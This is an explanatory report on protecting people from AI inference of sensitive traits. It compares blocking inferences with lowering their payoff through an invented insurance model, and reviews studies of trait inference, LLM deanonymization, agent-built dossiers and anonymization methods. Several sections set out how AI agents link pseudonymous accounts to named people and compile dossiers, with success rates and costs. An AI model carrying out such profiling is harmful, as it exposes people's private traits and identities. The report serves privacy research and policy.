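# Protecting people from sensitive AI inferences: blocking the inference or lowering its payoff

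## Two protections against harmful inference, and what an inference is worth

A sensitive trait is a fact about a person that others may use to harm or exclude them, such as a genetic risk, a pregnancy, a religion or a sexual orientation. Most people protect such facts by keeping quiet about them, but others may still infer them from other data. *What We Don't Know They Know* (Holder, 2020), a study of European and Californian data protection law, defines an inference as information that one can reasonably predict from data already to hand, such as concluding that the day is hot after seeing bright sunshine through the window. An inference is sensitive when it uses data about a person to reach a conclusion about one of their sensitive traits. Wrong conclusions count as well as right ones, since a person can lose a job over either.

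Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, built an app that asks for permissions popular social media apps commonly request (photos, location, contacts, calendar) and instructs AI models to speculate about the phone's owner from the data. One participant's calendar had an entry with a name and the word "Ultrasound", from which the model inferred a medical appointment, possibly related to a pregnancy. The owner had agreed to share the calendar but had not told the app about a pregnancy. In other cases the system inferred membership of the Latter-day Saints church from an organization's name in a contact list, and left-leaning politics from the neighborhood's voting history. It was often wrong, as one would expect, since an ultrasound may be of a knee and the name may be a sister's. Participants rated 17.8% of its conclusions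 extremely inaccurate.

The consequences depend on who holds the conclusion. A shop might send the owner coupons for baby clothes, while an employer might quietly drop her from a shortlist. There are two broad ways to protect her.

Blocking means trying to stop someone from making the sensitive inference. The phone's owner can withhold or alter the data, an engineer can restrict the model, and a legislature can forbid the act of inferring. Lowering the payoff means allowing the inference but reducing what anyone gains by acting on it. The most familiar way to do this is a ban on use, which forbids taking a trait into account in a given decision and penalizes anyone who does. Other ways are to require equal terms for everyone, or to compensate businesses that would otherwise lose money by treating people alike. The Straits Times' *AI can uncover others' secrets. Can we resist judging and sharing?*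 (2026) reports one such ban in Maryland, which starts on 1 October 2026 and stops food retailers from using consumers' personal data to charge them different prices. Under a rule like this, a retailer may still infer that a shopper is pregnant but loses one way of making money from it.

The two protections overlap somewhat. A law against inferring a fact counts as blocking because it aims to prevent the inference, but it works through penalties, just as a ban on using the fact does. Some statutes forbid both obtaining a fact and using it. The distinction still matters because the two protections fail for different reasons.

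### Collection or use

This choice predates today's AI. Privacy protection long relied on the moment of collection, when a company gives notice of what it gathers and the individual consents. A rival school wanted the law to let information flow and regulate how people use it. MacCarthy's conference paper *New Directions in Privacy* (2010) opens with a quotation urging regulators to do this.

The rival view became official advice in 2014. President Obama had ordered a review of big data that January and asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of scientists and engineers, to cover the technology. The first recommendation in PCAST's *Big Data and Privacy* (2014) was that policy should focus more on the actual uses of data and less on its collection and analysis. The council defined a use as a specific event that can cause an adverse consequence or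 harm to an individual or a class of people.

The council argued, roughly, that a rule at the point of collection has to judge data before anyone can know what they will reveal. A sensitive fact may emerge only when someone combines the data set with another one, or applies an algorithm that nobody has yet invented. The council thought consent did not help, since only "in some fantasy world" do users read the notices they click through. It thought anonymizing the data did not help for long, because the chance of linking a record back to a name grows with the amount of other data available. It also argued that limits strict enough to work would destroy the benefits, since the same records that might lose someone a job can improve medical treatment.

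The council doubted that regulation could target the remaining middle stage, where someone analyzes the data and draws the conclusion. This doubt applies directly to AI inference. The council reasoned that analysis does not touch the individual and may have no outward sign, so "mere inference about an individual" may not be a feasible target of regulation unless someone publishes or uses the result. A use is an identifiable event and carries some evidence of intent.

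PCAST left room for earlier intervention. It thought controls on collection might succeed in explicitly private settings, such as measuring someone's health, if meaningful consent were possible. It also suggested that the law could regulate the "moment of particularization", when an analyst turns a general pattern into a statement about one individual, if it also required records of where data came from and audits of who used the data. For its own preferred approach, PCAST cautioned that technical measures that make violators easier to catch deter only when backed by laws with civil or criminal penalties.

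The council said its job was to compare what was technically feasible, and it did not set out to decide what people are entitled to keep to themselves. Its members included Google's executive chairman and Craig Mundie, who advised Microsoft's chief executive and had argued in *Foreign Affairs* that spring for regulating the use of data instead of its collection. Companies that depend on data have an obvious interest in that approach. The feasibility argument does not depend on who made it, however, and later developments have supported it. Solove (2026), in *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law*, points out that AI can now readily derive sensitive data from combinations of ordinary data, which undermines any law that reserves special protection for sensitive data.

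A more basic objection is that an inference can harm someone even if nobody uses it. Pan (2016), in *Get to Know Me*, imagines a film viewer who chooses to share her ratings with Netflix, and an algorithm that predicts from them that she is probably gay. She agreed to disclose only the ratings, and on Pan's account the company wrongs her by working out her orientation, even if it never uses the conclusion. The wrongs Pan lists include the learning of private information itself, limits on personal autonomy and the loss of anonymity. Pan objects to an analysis when it relies on an unexpected correlation, infers something particularly sensitive, and breaches "contextual integrity", the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's term for the norms that govern information in the setting where a person shared it.

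If Pan's argument is right, lowering the payoff leaves part of the harm in place even when it works perfectly, because an employer who treats a pregnant woman fairly still knows about her pregnancy. But the argument is about what a protection should achieve, and it does not answer PCAST's point about what a regulator can see. Regulators would still find it hard to police a wrong that happens entirely on a company's servers.

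### Secrecy as a defense against discrimination

Lawyers concerned with discrimination also considered this choice, and some doubted that privacy would help them much. Dwork and Mulligan (2013) argued that privacy controls and greater transparency fail to address the classifications that big data analysis produces, and that giving people control over their data affects the fairness of outcomes only indirectly.

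Others saw secrecy as a way to prevent discrimination, since an employer cannot act on a fact it never learns. Genetic information was the test case in the United States. Roberts recounts in *Protecting privacy to prevent discrimination* that early state laws stopped employers from using genetic information against workers but not from obtaining it. The first federal bill on the subject, in 1990, would instead have outlawed unauthorized disclosure, but it died in committee. Scholars were also divided between privacy rights and discrimination law, and many treated the two as separate projects with separate moral foundations.

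Roberts thought in 2015 that the separation was a mistake. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 forbids employers to discriminate based on genetic information or to acquire it. She reads the ban on acquisition as a means of preventing discrimination. Congress put that ban in the part of the statute that deals with discrimination, and the act's heading mentions discrimination but not privacy. She would extend the approach to other traits that an employer cannot see at a glance, such as religion.

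Privacy rules are attractive partly because violations can be easier to prove. Alex Long, reviewing the article for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, explains that a worker who alleges discrimination must often prove that the employer intended it, which is difficult. Under a privacy rule, the worker needs to show only that the employer improperly obtained the information or tried to. The Americans with Disabilities Act restricts what employers may ask about disability, and on its face an employer violates it by asking a prohibited question. But Long cautions that federal appeals courts in 1998 and 1999 refused damages without a "tangible injury", usually an adverse employment decision. Requiring that injury turns a privacy rule back into a discrimination rule and removes the advantage in proof.

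Strahilevitz (2008), in *Privacy versus Antidiscrimination*, had argued something close to the opposite. Many employers want to avoid hiring people with criminal records. If the law hides the records, those employers guess, and in the United States they guess by race, so the secrecy harms Black men who have never broken the law. His main evidence is a survey by the economists Harry Holzer, Steven Raphael and Michael Stoll, who asked employers about their most recent hire for a job that did not need a college degree. Among employers who ran criminal background checks, 24% had hired a Black worker, against 14.8% of those who ran none. The difference was larger among employers who said they would not hire ex-offenders, as one would expect if guesswork were to blame.

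This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Employers who run checks may differ from those who don't in ways the survey missed, although the gap remained after an adjustment for who had applied. Two researchers compared states with more and less accessible criminal records and got conflicting results from nearly the same data. Where records were more accessible, one found slightly lower employment among young Black men, while the other found higher wages for Black workers. Strahilevitz discounts both results because commercial brokers sell national records to employers in every state, and he accepts his preferred study only tentatively.

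Strahilevitz and Roberts disagree less than their titles suggest, because both favor concealing traits that discrimination law protects. Strahilevitz would publish facts that the law allows an employer to weigh, but not who has HIV, who is pregnant or who is a Mormon, because under the law these things should not count against anyone. He holds to this even though secrecy exposes women who are not pregnant to an employer's guesses. He also warns that blocking one inference does not remove the wish to make it, and the decision-maker may fall back on a cruder one that affects more innocent people. Schneider similarly warns in *Analogous Wrongs* that although privacy can guard against discrimination under certain conditions, relying on it for that purpose may add to the burdens of the people already at risk.

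All of these arguments assumed that concealment was possible. In 2008, an employer who obeyed a rule against asking about pregnancy usually did not find out, but an employer with a capable AI model and some purchase records might find out without asking. Whether that employer tries depends partly on money. Strahilevitz writes that if the expected legal sanction for screening people by a protected characteristic is high enough, the law will move decision-makers away from screening altogether, but if it is low, many will continue.

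### The payoff from an inference

Consider a firm that could infer a sensitive trait and act on it. Its net gain is

**net gain = value of the cases found − cost of inferring − (chance of being caught × penalty)**

The first term is what the firm earns or saves by acting on the inference, minus the cost of its mistakes. It depends on recall, the share of people with the trait whom the firm finds, and on precision, the share of people it flags who have the trait. The second term is the cost of data, computing and staff. The last is the expected penalty, which a firm can treat as another business cost. If the sum is positive, a firm that cares only about money will make the inference and use it.

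Blocking an inference lowers recall or raises the cost of making it. Lowering the payoff reduces the value of each case found, as compensation does, or raises the expected penalty, as a ban on use does.

For most of history, the cost of investigating people did much to protect them, without any need for legislation. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) observe that the average person was never worth the effort of an investigation, and report that AI agents match professional investigators at one eighteenth of the price.

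The model describes someone who wants a profit and calculates whether an inference will produce one. It fits insurers, lenders and large employers fairly well, but it fits a jealous former partner badly, because the value of the discovery to such a person can't be measured in money. It also leaves out the harm that Pan describes, which does not depend on anyone's gain.

### An insurer with a classifier

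Suppose that 10,000 people apply for an insurance policy that pays $100,000 on a claim. One in a hundred carries a trait, perhaps a gene variant, that raises the chance of a claim from 2% to 10%. The insurer's expected payout is therefore $2,000 for each non-carrier and $10,000 for each carrier. If it cannot tell them apart, it must charge everyone the same pooled premium. Leaving aside overheads and profit, it breaks even at $2,080, which is 99% of $2,000 plus 1% of $10,000. At that price the insurer loses an average of $7,920 on each carrier and makes $80 on each non-carrier. This invented example ignores adverse selection, the tendency of people who know they are high-risk to buy more insurance when the price does not reflect their risk.

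Now the insurer acquires a classifier, a program that sorts applicants into probable carriers and everyone else. The classifier has a recall of 80%, so it finds 80 of the 100 carriers. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 non-carriers, or 495 people. The insurer refuses all 575 flagged applicants. It avoids losses of 80 × $7,920 = $633,600 and gives up profits of 495 × $80 = $39,600, which leaves it $594,000 ahead before paying for the inference.

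Of the people the insurer turned away, 86% do not have the trait, so the inference has a precision of only 14%. That harms the 495 non-carriers it refused, but the insurer has little reason to mind, because refusing one carrier saves enough to cover the profit lost by refusing 99 non-carriers. Firms may therefore have no reason to abandon an inference just because it is imprecise. The insurer could also accept the flagged applicants and charge them $3,113 each, the average cost of their group. If they all paid, it would gain the same $594,000, and the 495 non-carriers would be paying over 50% more than their own risk warrants.

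Whether the scheme is worth running depends on the cost of inference. At $50 a person, the insurer spends $500,000 on its 10,000 applicants and keeps $94,000, a thin return for a legally risky project. At $1 a person, it spends $10,000 and keeps $584,000. Both prices are plausible. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) found that building a comprehensive profile of one person with a commercial AI model cost less than $3.

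Suppose a blocking measure halves the classifier's recall to 40% and leaves its false alarms unchanged. If inference costs $50 a person, the insurer would now lose $222,800 and drop the idea. At $1 a person, it would still make $267,200. At $50, lowering recall from 80% to 68% is enough to make the insurer give up. At $1, recall has to fall to a little over 6%, which is barely better than flagging 5% of applicants at random and finding 5% of the carriers. If blocking instead raises the cost of inference and leaves recall at 80%, the insurer continues until that cost exceeds $59.40 a person.

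A ban on use penalizes an insurer for refusing carriers but doesn't restrict the classifier. If the insurer has a 5% chance of being caught, the penalty must exceed $584,000 ÷ 0.05, or about $11.7 million, to make obeying the law cheaper. When inference costs $50 a person, the same calculation gives $1.9 million. The fall in the price of inference has multiplied the necessary penalty by six, although the law, the trait and the number of people refused are unchanged. A penalty of $11.7 million comes to about $20,300 for each of the 575 people refused, or $146,000 each if only the 80 real carriers could bring a claim.

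| Cost per person | Classifier | Gain before inference costs | Net gain | Penalty needed at a 5% chance of being caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $50 | 80% recall | $594,000 | $94,000 | $1.9 million |
| $50 | 40% recall | $277,200 | −$222,800 | none |
| $1 | 80% recall | $594,000 | $584,000 | $11.7 million |
| $1 | 40% recall | $277,200 | $267,200 | $5.3 million |
| $1 | 100% recall, no false alarms | $792,000 | $782,000 | $15.6 million |

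Cheaper and more accurate inference therefore weakens both protections. A blocking measure that makes an expensive or mediocre classifier unprofitable leaves a cheap and accurate one profitable. A ban on use also needs a larger penalty, because fines set when inference cost $50 a person would no longer deter use once that cost fell far enough.

A better classifier does not weaken the two protections equally, though. The insurer can never save more than the $792,000 that the 100 carriers would cost it, so at a 5% chance of being caught, the required penalty levels off at around $15.8 million however good the classifier becomes. If regulators raised that chance to 20%, a $4 million penalty would be enough even against a perfect classifier that cost nothing to run. Compensation is less sensitive still, because paying the insurer $7,920 for every carrier it covers would leave it nothing to gain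 from refusing one at any level of accuracy. Some insurance markets use risk adjustment schemes based on this idea.

The table gives a reason to combine the two strategies: halving recall more than halves the penalty that a ban needs. But blocking can also make a ban harder to enforce. *Private Again* (2026), a law article, considers shoppers who send an AI agent to browse, pay and review for them without revealing whom it represents. A seller that cannot identify its buyers has no profile from which to infer anything. However, a buyer who suspects discrimination normally has to show how the seller treated comparable people without the trait, and anonymous transactions leave no record of that. If anonymity in the insurance example halved recall but also halved the chance of catching the insurer, from 5% to 2.5%, the penalty needed would be $10.7 million, only slightly below the $11.7 million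 needed with no blocking.

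## Measuring what can be inferred, and at what cost

The payoff of an inference depends on how many of the right people it finds, how many of the wrong people it flags, and how much each attempt costs. Anyone choosing a protection needs at least rough values for all three. Researchers have published many measurements since 2023, but the headline numbers come from quite different tasks, and readers can easily apply one to a threat it has little to do with.

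It helps to separate three abilities. Trait inference means guessing a fact about someone from indirect signs, as when a model guesses from a calendar entry about an ultrasound that someone is pregnant. Re-identification means working out who is behind a pseudonymous account. Dossier-building means collecting scattered public facts about a known person in one file.

Different adversaries need different abilities. An insurer already has the applicant's name and wants to know about her health. A government trying to identify an anonymous critic may have read all of the critic's posts and lack only the name. A stalker may know the name and want the address. The abilities also build on one another. An employer that learns a forum user has epilepsy can do little with that until it learns that the user is one of its applicants.

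### Guessing traits from indirect signs

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) is the early benchmark for trait inference and is now mostly of historical interest. The researchers collected 520 public Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. They read the comments themselves and recorded what they could infer about each writer's age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, location and place of birth. Then they gave the comments to nine language models and compared the models' answers with their own. OpenAI's GPT-4 did best. Its first guess matched the human label 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2%. Larger models did better than smaller ones, with the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 scoring 51% and the largest 66%.

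The researchers took about 112 hours to label the profiles, or roughly 13 minutes per profile. They estimated that a model could do the same work at 1/100 of the cost and in 1/240 of the time.

The 85.5%, however, covers only the labels the researchers were at least "quite certain" about, which left 1,066, or about two per profile out of a possible eight. They therefore tested the models only where the comments contained clues strong enough for a careful human reader, and the score doesn't show how often a model would have invented an answer for the other six. The labels were also the researchers' own readings, which they did not check with the people who wrote the comments. In one respect the test was harder for the models, because the human readers could see which forum each comment came from and search the web for difficult cases.

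Accuracy also varied widely between attributes, which the average doesn't show. GPT-4 got sex right 97.8% of the time, but that question has few possible answers. It got income right 62.5% of the time, based on only 40 labels. The eight attributes did not include health conditions, religion or sexual orientation.

Radway and colleagues ran their app on the phones of 465 American adults, recruited through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, and asked each owner to grade five conclusions about themselves. The owners rated 48.8% of the conclusions accurate and another 16.7% somewhat accurate. For comparison, the researchers cite an earlier finding that major data brokers were right about people's gender and age bracket 24.4% of the time on average.

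The system drafted a number of conclusions and kept the five that seemed most sensitive, specific and likely to be true, so the ratings measure something close to precision. Its recall is unknown, because nobody counted the sensitive facts on each phone that it missed. Also, 23.9% of the conclusions concerned the user "or someone close to them", which made them vague and hard to get wrong. A statement that the user or someone close to her has a child with a genetic condition may be true, but it would be of little use to an insurer.

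Few of the conclusions were about the traits people most need to keep private. Location accounted for 24.7% of them and finances for 17.4%, compared with 8.5% for medical conditions, 4.5% for religion, 1.4% for sexual orientation and 0.3% for reproductive health. With five conclusions for each of 465 participants, roughly 33 were about sexual orientation and six about reproductive health. Six cases are too few to calculate a reliable accuracy rate for pregnancy.

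Radway and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound, with good reason. They used freely available models without any special training, looked at only ten photos per phone and limited the computing to three minutes a person. A large advertising company could do far more. Their sample is a weakness, though. About half of the eligible recruits declined to take part, and those who agreed were poorer than the country as a whole, with 28.7% earning under $25,000 a year compared with 8.2% of the population. The lower incomes probably reduced the measured accuracy, because wrong guesses about income caused a third of the errors participants described. The model tended to assume that people in well-off areas were well off themselves.

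### Linking an account to a person

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, February 2026) tested whether AI agents could go beyond accurate guesses about a pseudonymous writer and identify the writer by name. The researchers found 338 users of Hacker News, a technology discussion site, whose public profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages, which showed who each user was. They then removed names, links and other direct identifiers, gave an agent a summary of what remained and let it search the web.

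The agent named the right person in 226 cases and the wrong person in 25, and gave no answer for the rest. That is 67% recall at 90% precision. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, so a correct identification cost roughly $1.50 to $6.

Results elsewhere were weaker. On two smaller sets of Reddit users, the agent reached a recall of 25–52% at a precision of 72–90%. The researchers also tried it on real pseudonymous material, a set of partly redacted interviews with scientists that the AI company Anthropic had published. They had no answer key, so they checked the matches by hand. Of the 33 scientists who talked about their past research, they judged that the agent had identified nine correctly and two incorrectly.

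A separate experiment used a fixed set of candidates instead of the open web, which allowed a comparison with older techniques. The researchers tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to their owners' accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. At 99% precision, a statistical method adapted from a well-known attack on anonymized Netflix ratings found 0.1% of the matching accounts, while a method built on language models found 45.1%. Recall depends on the precision required, and the language-model method's recall rose to 54.2% when the researchers lowered the requirement to 90%.

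A larger pool of candidates protects people less than one might hope. At 90% precision, recall fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues extrapolate that it would be about 45% with a million, but no one has tested this.

All of these samples lean toward people who are easy to find. Someone who links a forum account to a LinkedIn page is not trying to hide, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that removing the link afterwards doesn't make that person a careful pseudonymous writer. In another test, they split each Reddit film fan's posts into two profiles and tried to match them. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of the users who had mentioned only one film in both halves and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. A person who posts little may be much safer than the averages suggest.

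Researchers had already inferred traits from pseudonymous accounts without automating the step of linking an account to a person. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a system of four cooperating agents that extracts personal attributes from online activity. Lermen and colleagues report that the system was right about 85–92% of attributes, but that its developers searched LinkedIn by hand to connect a profile to a person. An assessor who read only the accuracy figure might wrongly conclude that the system could identify people on its own.

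### Assembling a dossier

Courts have for some time treated compiling a dossier on someone as a privacy problem, even when each fact in it is already public. Paleka and colleagues cite a 2014 ruling in which the EU's highest court made Google remove from its search results a 1998 newspaper notice about one man's debt, although the notice was public.

The finding that AI agents match professional investigators at one eighteenth of the price comes from a fairly small contest. Three investigators and the agents tried to answer 88 questions about the same seven consenting volunteers, according to 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese press account of the study. The investigators could use AI as well as their usual professional tools. After about four hours, they averaged 55% at a mean cost of $284. The agents reached the same score for $16 and, with a larger budget, 78% for $70.

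Seven people are too few to show how agents compare with investigators in general, and the contest covered only online work. A private investigator can also phone a neighbor or knock on a door. But an insurer or advertiser screening thousands of people would not send anyone door to door, so the online comparison is the relevant one for large-scale profiling.

In the larger second part of the study, the researchers produced dossiers on about 140 people, averaging 12,800 words and 12 photographs, for about $100 each. The 89 people who read their own dossier through and graded it gave it an average of 8.2 out of 10 for accuracy, and 80% found at least one item that shocked them. The median estimate was that a person would have needed 30 hours to do the same work, which 爱范儿 puts at about $2,200 at the investigators' rates. Some dossiers contained evidence of affairs, hidden relatives or home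 addresses. One participant wrote that the agent had worked out "infidelity I thought was well hidden" from the dates of two relationships.

These grades come from people who agreed to let an AI agent investigate them, and those with the most to hide may not have volunteered. Self-grading is still a better check than the researchers' judgment, because only the volunteer knows whether an inferred affair took place. It is a weaker check for omissions. Although a volunteer can notice that something is missing, the score of 8.2 doesn't show what share of a person's secrets the agent found. The 88 questions, which the researchers fixed in advance, come closer to measuring recall.

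*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (July 2026), a review of AI tools that investigate using public sources, concluded that researchers could demonstrate such agents under favorable conditions but could not yet validate them in deployment. The December study partly fills this gap because it used the live web, real people and a professional benchmark, but it involved no one who was actively trying to profit from the result.

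### Rare traits and wrong conclusions

Most of the attributes in these tests are ones everyone has, such as an age, an income and a place of birth. Only a few people have a particular gene variant or are pregnant in a given month, and accuracy is a poor measure of how well a program infers such rare traits. If one person in a hundred has a condition, a program that always answers "no" is 99% accurate but identifies none of the people who have it.

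The useful quantity is precision among the people who actually face the decision. It depends on recall, on the false-alarm rate (the share of people without the trait whom the classifier flags anyway) and on prevalence, the share of the population with the trait:

**precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ (recall × prevalence + false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence))**

The table applies this to two invented classifiers. One finds 90% of the people with the trait and wrongly flags 10% of the others, while the better one finds 99% and wrongly flags 1%.

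| Share of people with the trait | Precision at 90% recall, 10% false alarms | Precision at 99% recall, 1% false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 90% | 99% |
| 10% | 50% | 92% |
| 1% | 8% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 9% |

A researcher who tests the weaker classifier on equal numbers of people with and without the trait will truthfully report 90% precision. If an employer runs it on a workforce where one person in a hundred has the trait, eleven of every twelve people it flags will not have it. Even with the better classifier, which most people would call extremely accurate, only half the people flagged in that workforce will have the trait.

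Lermen and colleagues measured this effect directly, though for identities rather than traits. All 338 of their Hacker News users had a LinkedIn page to find, but many real accounts belong to people without one. So they ran another experiment with Reddit accounts, splitting each person's comments into an earlier and a later profile and trying to match the two. They added 5,000 accounts that had no match, so any match proposed for one of these was a false alarm. From the error rates, they calculated how the attack would perform as true matches became rarer, with precision held at 90%. If only one account in 10,000 had a match, the attack would still find about 9% of the matches.

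This result may mean that the attack works even in very unfavorable conditions, as the researchers suggest, but their test was too small to establish that. With one match in 10,000 and a recall of 9%, a precision of 90% allows only about one false alarm per million unmatched accounts. They tested 5,000, and even one false alarm among them would have lowered precision to about 4%, so the attack must have produced none at that setting. Zero errors in 5,000 trials is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of zero, but also with one of about 0.06%, the usual 95% upper limit. At 0.06%, over 98% of the names the attack proposed would be wrong. Only a much larger test could tell these cases apart.

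The experiment does show that an adversary can adapt by proposing a name only when the attack's confidence is very high. This gives high precision on rare cases but misses most of the targets. A blackmailer might accept that tradeoff, since a threat based on a wrong guess is useless, but an insurer that loses little by turning away a healthy applicant has no reason to demand such high confidence.

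The dossiers also contained mistakes, and 97% of participants found at least one in theirs, which is not surprising in a document of 12,800 words. Some mistakes were comic, such as an agent's conclusion that a Facebook account a family had set up for its cat belonged to the volunteer's sister. Another dossier accused a participant of exaggerating their achievements, which the participant thought could end a career. Participants judged that 13% of the false statements they assessed could do serious harm. A reader who has checked several statements in a dossier and found them true has little reason to doubt the others.

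Participants in the phone study also disliked errors. They were somewhat or very comfortable with 66% of the accurate conclusions, but with only 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones. One person whose income the model had overestimated worried about what the tax authorities or a burglar would conclude from it, though some participants were pleased to look richer than they were. A drop in accuracy is therefore not always a gain for privacy, because the errors may harm people who were never the target.

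### The figures to collect

None of these studies shows what a particular adversary could find out about a particular group, which is what someone designing a protection needs to know. An assessor will usually have to run a test, and should record recall, precision at the real prevalence, the cost per person, and who has access to the data and the model.

Assessors should measure recall on people whose trait they have established independently, for instance by asking volunteers. Selecting people whose posts already reveal the trait, as Staab and colleagues in effect did, makes the model look better than it is. Assessors should also report the budget behind each recall figure. In the contest with investigators, the agents would have looked mediocre at a budget of $16 and formidable at $70.

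The practical way to estimate precision is to measure recall on people with the trait and the false-alarm rate on people without it, then combine these with the trait's prevalence in the group in question, which may differ a good deal from the national figure. The sample of people without the trait has to be large. If a classifier makes no mistakes on 3,000 of them, the assessor can be reasonably confident that its false-alarm rate is below 0.1%. For a trait that affects one person in a thousand, half of the people flagged could still be false alarms.

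The relevant cost is per person screened, because an adversary pays for everyone it examines, including those without the trait. If one person in a hundred has the trait and recall is 80%, an adversary must screen 125 people on average to find one case. A $1 check costs $125 per case found, and a $100 dossier costs $12,500. Under the payoff model, an insurer that breaks even at $59.40 a person would not buy the dossier but might well buy the $16 investigation, if it found carriers as reliably. Prices fall quickly, so assessors should date their estimates and plan to repeat them.

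Getting access to a capable model is now a weak barrier to making these inferences. Lermen and colleagues used publicly available models through standard paid interfaces. The dossier agent relied on public web pages and data services that anyone can buy, although its creators did not release it. Lacsina reported in *This AI can search the web and piece together your life* (September 2026) that the facial-recognition company Clearview was testing a tool that uses a face match to find possible addresses, employers, aliases, associates and social media accounts.

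Adversaries therefore differ mainly in the data they have. A phone app with permission to read a calendar can see the ultrasound appointment, while an insurer may have only an application form and whatever is on the web. In the phone study, conclusions that drew on calendar entries and reminders were accurate 59.3% of the time, against 52.9% for those that drew on screenshots. So the assessor should test with the data that the adversary of concern actually holds or could cheaply buy, and test again when that adversary acquires a new source.

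## Blocking an inference in the data or in the model

Adversaries differ mainly in the data they hold, so a designer who wants to block an inference would normally start with the data and then turn to the model. The options, roughly in that order, are to withhold the data, remove or rewrite the words that reveal a trait, alter the text so that a model guesses wrongly, and train the model to refuse. The later options depend more on which model the adversary uses.

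### Withholding data

A person can choose not to post something or not to let an app read their calendar, and a company can choose not to collect a field it doesn't need. A better model cannot recover a record that nobody made, but it may make the same inference from other records.

Withholding data to block an inference also gives up whatever else the data would have been good for. This is a particular problem for medical questions, because the details that make a question sensitive are often the ones a good answer depends on. *Need to Know* (2026) compares ways of consulting a remote AI model without revealing too much. When a small model on the user's own device answered medical questions on its own, it scored 47.3 for usefulness. Sending out a rewritten question with some private details removed raised the score to 62.0. A more cautious rewriting method often removed evidence that the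 answer needed.

Withholding also does nothing about data that is already public. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, had a language model write 822 mock interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit question-and-answer forum. They removed the names and asked AI models to identify each interviewee. Three models that anyone can download named the right person in 15–28% of the interviews without web search, relying only on their training. Deleting a web page doesn't remove it from those models. The figure would probably be much lower for most people, because these interviewees had a public presence.

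People also have to know what to withhold. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 US adults short synthetic comments, each revealing one of eight attributes, such as age, income or place of birth. Each participant read four comments and rated how likely a language model was to infer each attribute. On average they spotted 48% of the revealed attributes, compared with 40% expected from random answers. They did best on location, at 67%, and worst on occupation, at 21%. All four attributes were spotted by 8% of participants, and 14% spotted none. The participants knew that the study was about privacy, which probably made them more alert than someone chatting with an AI assistant. But the comments weren't their own, and people may be better at noticing clues to their own secrets.

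### Removing or rewriting revealing words

The standard way to clean a text before sharing it is masking, in which a program blanks out names, places, dates and similar items. Masking takes little effort, and whoever publishes the text can do it without involving the people described. But it misses clues outside the kinds of items it looks for. *SynthPAI*, by Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues, includes a comment in which a masking tool had blanked out Tokyo and the name of a Japanese ghost. The comment still mentioned temples, retro pixel art and the frustrations of game development, and a model concluded that its author was a game developer in Tokyo.

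In *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024) tested masking on 426 Reddit profiles. A commercial tool from Microsoft lowered GPT-4's accuracy at guessing personal attributes only from 86.7% to 66.3%.

Masking programs can look far better than this, because developers often score them by the share of listed words they blank out. *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead scored them by what an adversary could still infer. Its benchmark has 675 documents, a mix of European Court of Human Rights judgments and synthetic online texts, with 7,040 facts about the 1,712 people mentioned. The researchers anonymized 295 of the documents, gave the results to a strong model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and counted the facts it could no longer recover. On the court judgments, one masking program hid 99.7% of direct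 identifiers such as names but protected only 33% of the facts.

Rewriting a text by hand often fails to block an inference. Wang and colleagues told participants which attribute each comment gave away and asked them to rewrite it so that a language model could no longer infer that attribute. Only 27.6% of the rewrites worked. ChatGPT, given the same task in a simple prompt, succeeded 50% of the time. Rescriber is a tool that detects personal information and replaces it with placeholders or vaguer words. Among the comments in which it detected any, placeholders blocked the inference in 24% and vaguer words in 12%.

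Many of the failed rewrites changed the wording but kept the clue. For example, one comment about driving people around revealed that its author was a taxi driver, and a participant changed the phrase to giving people rides. Another participant replaced "MBA" with "my degree", which worked. But vaguer wording is not always enough. When Rescriber changed "my wife" to "a family member", the model still inferred that the author was married, because people who travel with family often are.

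The researchers classified the strategies in 124 of the rewrites. Paraphrasing was the most common and worked 37% of the time, compared with 67% for replacing a specific term with a more general one and 71% for adding ambiguity (based on 14 examples). These percentages are useful only for comparing strategies, because the researchers chose the sample to include similar numbers of successful and failed rewrites.

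Staab and colleagues automated the rewriting with two language models. The first guesses the author's attributes and explains which parts of the text it relied on. The second uses that explanation to rewrite those parts, usually by making them less specific. These steps repeat until the first model can no longer guess the attributes or the process reaches a set number of rounds. With GPT-4 in both roles, the accuracy of a final GPT-4 attack fell to 45.3% after three rounds and 41.6% after five. Accuracy was about ten points higher when the researchers left out the guesses and repeatedly prompted GPT-4 to anonymize the text.

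The loop keeps texts more useful than masking does. Fifty participants rated synthetic texts treated with each method on a scale from 0 to 1. The loop's versions scored 0.89 for readability and 0.73 for keeping the original meaning, against 0.38 and 0.47 for the masked ones. Each round cost less than 3.5 cents per comment. The open model Llama 3.1 70B did almost as well as GPT-4, so a writer with suitable hardware can run the loop without sending the original text to an AI company. *GRASP* (2026) describes a single model trained to guess, rewrite and check how much meaning survives.

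After five rounds, the attack still got more than four in ten attributes right. Some of that accuracy comes from the topic. If someone writes about shades of lipstick, a model will guess that the writer is a woman even if the writer never mentions it, and a rewriter could prevent this only by changing the subject. The loop roughly halves the attack's accuracy. In the insurance example, cutting recall by about half stopped the insurer only when inference was expensive.

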